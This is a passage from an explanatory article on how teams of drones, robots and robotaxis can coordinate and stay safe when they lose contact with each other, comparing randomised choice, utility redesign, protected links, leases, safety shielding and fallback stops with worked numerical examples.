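The agent almost always takes the option that looks best when the temperature is close to zero, and is about equally likely to take any option when the temperature is very high. A blind agent uses the same formula, but its utilities leave out the other agents.

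For the two drones with sites worth 10 and 9, a temperature of 1 works very well. In the long run they average almost exactly 19 when they see each other. When both are blind they average 13.5, compared with 10 without randomness. A drone that sees its partner at the better site compares 0 for that site with 9 for the other, so it hardly ever chooses wrong. A blind drone compares 10 with 9, and these are close enough that it goes to the lesser site 27% of the time.

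The trade-off is harsher in Hill and colleagues' main numerical example. It has 100 agents, one of which can only go to a central site worth 1. Each of the other 99 can also go there, although it would add nothing. Otherwise it can choose from its own private sites, one worth 0.75, one worth 0.25 and 25 worth 0.01 each. Hill and colleagues highlight a temperature of 0.107, and the other rows follow from the same formula:

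| Temperature | Share of the best total, with observation | Share of the best total, all blind |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 1.3% |
| 0.08 | 99.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.107 | 97% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 22% |

At a temperature of 0.107, the agents lose 3 percentage points when they can see and gain almost 9 when they can't. The higher temperature therefore improves the average only if they are blind more than about a quarter of the time. Agents that could tell when they were blind could avoid this trade-off by raising the temperature only then.

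Hill and colleagues prove that in every game, for any limit the operator sets on the loss when agents can see, some temperature keeps the loss within that limit and the blind agents' total above zero. A total above zero is a weak guarantee, and the proof relies on agents who choose with some randomness occasionally hitting on the best plan by luck. Gharesifard and Smith showed that even without randomness, blind agents collect at least 1/n of the best total.

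A second theorem shows that no rule for setting the temperature protects blind agents in every game. Suppose a large team like the one in the example is given more and more private sites that are worth almost nothing. If the temperature stays above some fixed level, the agents end up scattered over the poor sites, because many small probabilities add up to a large one. Lowering the temperature towards zero to prevent this makes blind agents crowd onto the central site again. With 1,000 poor sites per agent instead of 25, even agents that can see would lose about half of the best total at a temperature of 0.107. An operator who knows which sites are poor could remove them from the agents' lists.

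### Changing what agents maximise

Designers can also change the agents' utilities to suit a known pattern of who sees whom. In Singh, Wesley and Brown's *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025), an agent's utility for a site is the site's value multiplied by a factor that depends on how many agents, including itself, the agent sees there. With the marginal-contribution utility, the factor is 1 if the agent sees nobody else at the site and 0 otherwise.

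To choose better factors, designers need to know the number of agents, who sees whom and how a site's value depends on its number of visitors, but not which sites there will be. There are infinitely many possible games, but the worst case depends only on how many agents of each kind visit a site in the equilibrium, in the best plan or in both. This leaves a finite list of site types, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the factors with the best guarantee.

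For two drones that see each other, the best factor for a shared site is 1/2, which raises the guarantee from 1/2 to 2/3. In an earlier example, drone A occupied the site worth 10, the only one drone B could reach, and B stayed at home. With the new factor, B can earn 5 by joining A. A's utility then falls to 5, so A moves to the site worth 9, and the team collects 19 instead of 10.

This doesn't work if A is blind. A blind agent never sees anybody else at a site, so the same factor applies to all its options, and A prefers 10 to 9 whatever the factor is. Changing the factors can therefore only help through the agents that can see, and Singh and colleagues find that this isn't enough in covering games. In their calculations for a team of 15 with at least one blind agent, no set of factors had a better guarantee than marginal contribution.

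They also tried a different objective, in which j visitors produce √j times a site's value. They kept the factors that are best when all agents see each other, even as some or all agents became blind or isolated. The guarantee stayed close to the best that any factors could achieve for the damaged network. Designers may therefore not have to predict which agents will lose contact. But this is a numerical result for one team size and one objective, and even the best guarantee for a damaged network can be low.

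### Protecting the links that matter

If a team can keep only some of its links, it helps to know which to reinforce. The algorithm from Collins and colleagues starts from a plan in which no two agents share a site and each would do worse by changing only its own choice. It then lets each agent see whoever occupies a better site that it could also reach.

In their four-agent example, with the values multiplied by ten, the sites are worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. Every agent can reach every site, except that agent 4 can't reach the one worth 8. In the starting plan, agents 1 to 4 take the sites in order of value, for a total of 30. The algorithm gives these links:

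- Agent 1 already has the best site, so it doesn't need to see anybody.
- Agent 2 needs to see agent 1.
- Agent 3 needs to see agents 1 and 2.
- Agent 4 needs to see agents 1 and 3, but not agent 2, whose site it can't reach.

With these five of the twelve possible links, the plan is the only equilibrium. Agent 1 goes to the site worth 9 whatever happens, agent 2 sees this and takes the one worth 8, and so on for the remaining agents.

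The plan depends on each of the five. If agent 2 loses sight of agent 1, it joins agent 1 at the site worth 9. Agent 3 then takes the site worth 8 and agent 4 the one worth 7, so the total falls to 24. If agent 4 also loses sight of agent 1, it joins agents 1 and 2, and the total falls to 17.

Adding a link can also do harm. If agent 2 can see agent 3 as well, the original plan is still an equilibrium, but there is now another in which agents 2 and 3 swap sites. Agent 4 sees agent 3 at the site worth 8 but can't see agent 2 at the site worth 7, so it chooses that site too. The total is again 24.

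With other sets of links, the agents never settle. In another of Collins and colleagues' examples, agent 1 takes a site worth 9 and agent 2, seeing this, takes one worth 8. Agent 3 can't see agent 1, so it also goes to the site worth 9. Agent 1 sees agent 3 arrive and moves to a site worth 7, so agent 2 moves to the site worth 9, and the switching continues.

The algorithm works only if the agents can all choose different sites and no agent can reach two sites of equal value. For 1,000 agents with 11 options each, the whole calculation, including the search for a starting plan, takes milliseconds. A team could repeat it whenever the sites change, provided somebody knows every site's value and which agents can reach it.

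A planner who knows all this could instead assign each agent a site, which would require no links. With the smallest set of links, the team also adapts poorly when an agent breaks down. If agent 1 drops out of the four-agent example, agent 2 takes the site worth 9. Agent 4 can't see agent 2, so it goes there too, and with agent 3 at the site worth 8, the team collects 17. The remaining three would collect 21 with fixed assignments and 24 with full observation. The algorithm is therefore more useful for deciding which links to repair first than for deciding which to remove.

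Links that fail only some of the time are less of a problem. In Aydın and Eksin's *Decentralized Inertial Best-Response with Voluntary and Limited Communication in Random Communication Networks* (2021), each agent estimates what the others usually do and chooses the best response, but sometimes repeats its previous action instead. Aydın and Eksin prove that, in a broad class of games, the agents reach an equilibrium if, whenever one of them repeats an action for long enough, each of the others has some chance of learning it. If half of all messages get through, for example, ten copies of the same message will all be lost only about once in 1,000 times. In simulations, agents that sent messages only when they had something new to report reached an equilibrium as quickly as agents that sent messages constantly, while sending fewer than half as many. However, the equilibrium may be a bad one.

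### Slowing down and keeping apart

Agents that can collide also need a way to stay safe until contact returns.

Suppose two warehouse robots are 20 metres apart and driving towards each other at 2 metres per second when they lose contact. Each needs 1 metre to stop. The gap shrinks by 4 metres per second, so both must start braking within

(20 − 2) / 4 = 4.5 seconds

At half the speed, each needs only 0.25 metres to stop, and they have 9.75 seconds. A larger distance also gives them more time. But these limits assume that both robots brake. If only one stops and the other can't see it, they will still collide.

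A drone that loses the radio link to its pilot usually follows a programmed plan, such as hovering, landing or flying back to where it took off. In the United States, a remotely piloted aircraft with a transponder also signals the loss with a special code, 7400, so that controllers can keep other traffic away from its planned route. The drone can't receive instructions, but others can work around it because they know what it will do next. (Losing the link to the pilot isn't the same as losing sight of other aircraft, though a drone whose pilot watches for traffic loses both.)

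The rules are still incomplete. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, set an international standard for these command links in *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), but it became applicable only on 26 November 2026. According to the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, an ICAO commission has recommended postponing a related standard on international drone operations until November 2030. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that US rules for drones flying beyond their pilot's sight were still under review on 3 December 2026.

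An agent that sees poorly may not have to stop at once. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns each camera image into a list of possible situations. Engineers adjust it on sample images so that the list includes the true situation with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The agent may take an action only if that action is safe in every situation on the list. For example, a robot that can't tell whether a junction is empty or has another robot in it is allowed to wait but not to drive on.

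In a simulation of an airplane taxiing, this method made unsafe situations less likely than a filter that assumed perfect vision. The 95% guarantee holds only if conditions resemble those in the sample images, so it may fail in unfamiliar weather or during an attack. When no action is safe in every situation on the list, Scarbro and colleagues expect the system to stop operating or a person to take over.

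### Agreeing on when to switch

A fallback can fail if the agents don't all switch to it together. In the tunnel example, robots 4 to 6 appointed a new leader while robot 1 still treated itself as leader. The robots couldn't agree on the change because the link they needed was the one that had failed, which is also why the generals couldn't agree on an attack.

Computer systems often avoid this with a lease, which is a permission that expires. Suppose robot 1 may let others into the tunnel only while at least four of the six robots, counting itself, have confirmed it as leader within the last ten seconds. A robot that has confirmed one leader may not confirm another for 12 seconds. When the link fails and splits the group three against three, robot 1 soon runs out of confirmations and stops admitting robots. Robot 4 can't collect four confirmations either, so there are never two leaders.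 (A new leader would also have to wait until any robot already in the tunnel had time to leave.)

This works without any message about the failure, but the robots' clocks must run at nearly the same speed, and the tunnel stays closed until the link returns. If the group had split into four robots and two, the four could have kept working.

The designers could instead fix the roles in advance. For example, robots from the west could enter only in even minutes and robots from the east only in odd ones, early enough to get out before the other side's turn. The robots would then not have to detect that the link had failed. However, they would often wait outside an empty tunnel, even when the link was working.

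### When everyone stops at once

It can be dangerous for a whole fleet of cars to stop at once, even though one car stopping at the roadside is usually a minor nuisance. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Robotaxis generally pull over when something goes wrong, but some of these stopped in the fast lane, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). No injuries were reported, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles hitting them from behind. Police blamed a "system failure", so it isn't clear whether the cars had lost a connection.

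A fallback rule therefore needs to consider where a car ends up as well as whether it stops. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a late drafting change that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new wording fits the problem better because a car that brakes in a fast lane has carried out a manoeuvre but may not have reduced the risk.

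Asking a person for help can also fail when many cars do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as designed, and crossed more than 7,000 of them in one day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a surge of these requests created a backlog that delayed responses and added to the congestion.

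Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If requests jump to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. (These figures are illustrative and not Waymo's.) Each request may be sensible by itself, but a car that waits 15 minutes at a junction blocks everyone behind it.

A comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff might have to move them in a particular order. That is hard to do if the system treats every car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or fire.

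Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Waymo also announced a software update to help them cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the cars send fewer requests, staff are less likely to fall behind, but the cars must make more of the difficult decisions themselves.

### Remedies that work without warning

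The remedies differ most in what designers have to know beforehand and whether an agent has to notice that it can't see the others.

| Remedy | What designers must know in advance | Must agents notice the loss? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice at a fixed temperature | Roughly what the options are worth and how many there are | No | Some mistakes even when agents can see |
| Redesigned utilities | Who sees whom, and how visitors add value | No, if the same utilities stay in use | No gain in covering games with blind agents |
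| Protected links | Every site's value and who can reach it | No, while those links last | Poor results if an agent or a link drops out |
| Fixed roles or time slots | The tasks and who will do them | No | Idle time, and no adjustment to breakdowns |
| Leases | How many agents there are, and how far their clocks can drift | No, because permission simply expires | Work stops if no part of the group has a majority |
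| Acting only if safe in every possible situation | Sample images from similar conditions | Partly, since the agent must recognise its own uncertainty | Sometimes no action is allowed |
| Stopping, slowing or keeping a distance | Speeds, braking distances and safe places to stop | Yes, unless the agents always drive cautiously | Delay, and a new hazard if everyone stops |

A remedy that is always in use works even when nobody notices that members have lost sight of each other, but it also makes the group less efficient when nothing is wrong. Two drones can always use a little randomness, since it barely affects their performance while they can see each other. Warehouse robots that always drove at half speed would be safer after a failure, but every trip would take twice as long.

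A remedy that starts only after a loss uses fewer resources, but detecting the loss takes time. The two robots 20 metres apart had 4.5 seconds to start braking. If they exchange a heartbeat every second and wait until three in a row are missing, about three of those seconds pass before either robot reacts. Designers therefore have to allow for the detection delay when they set the normal driving distance, because the robots cannot agree on a larger one after contact has failed.
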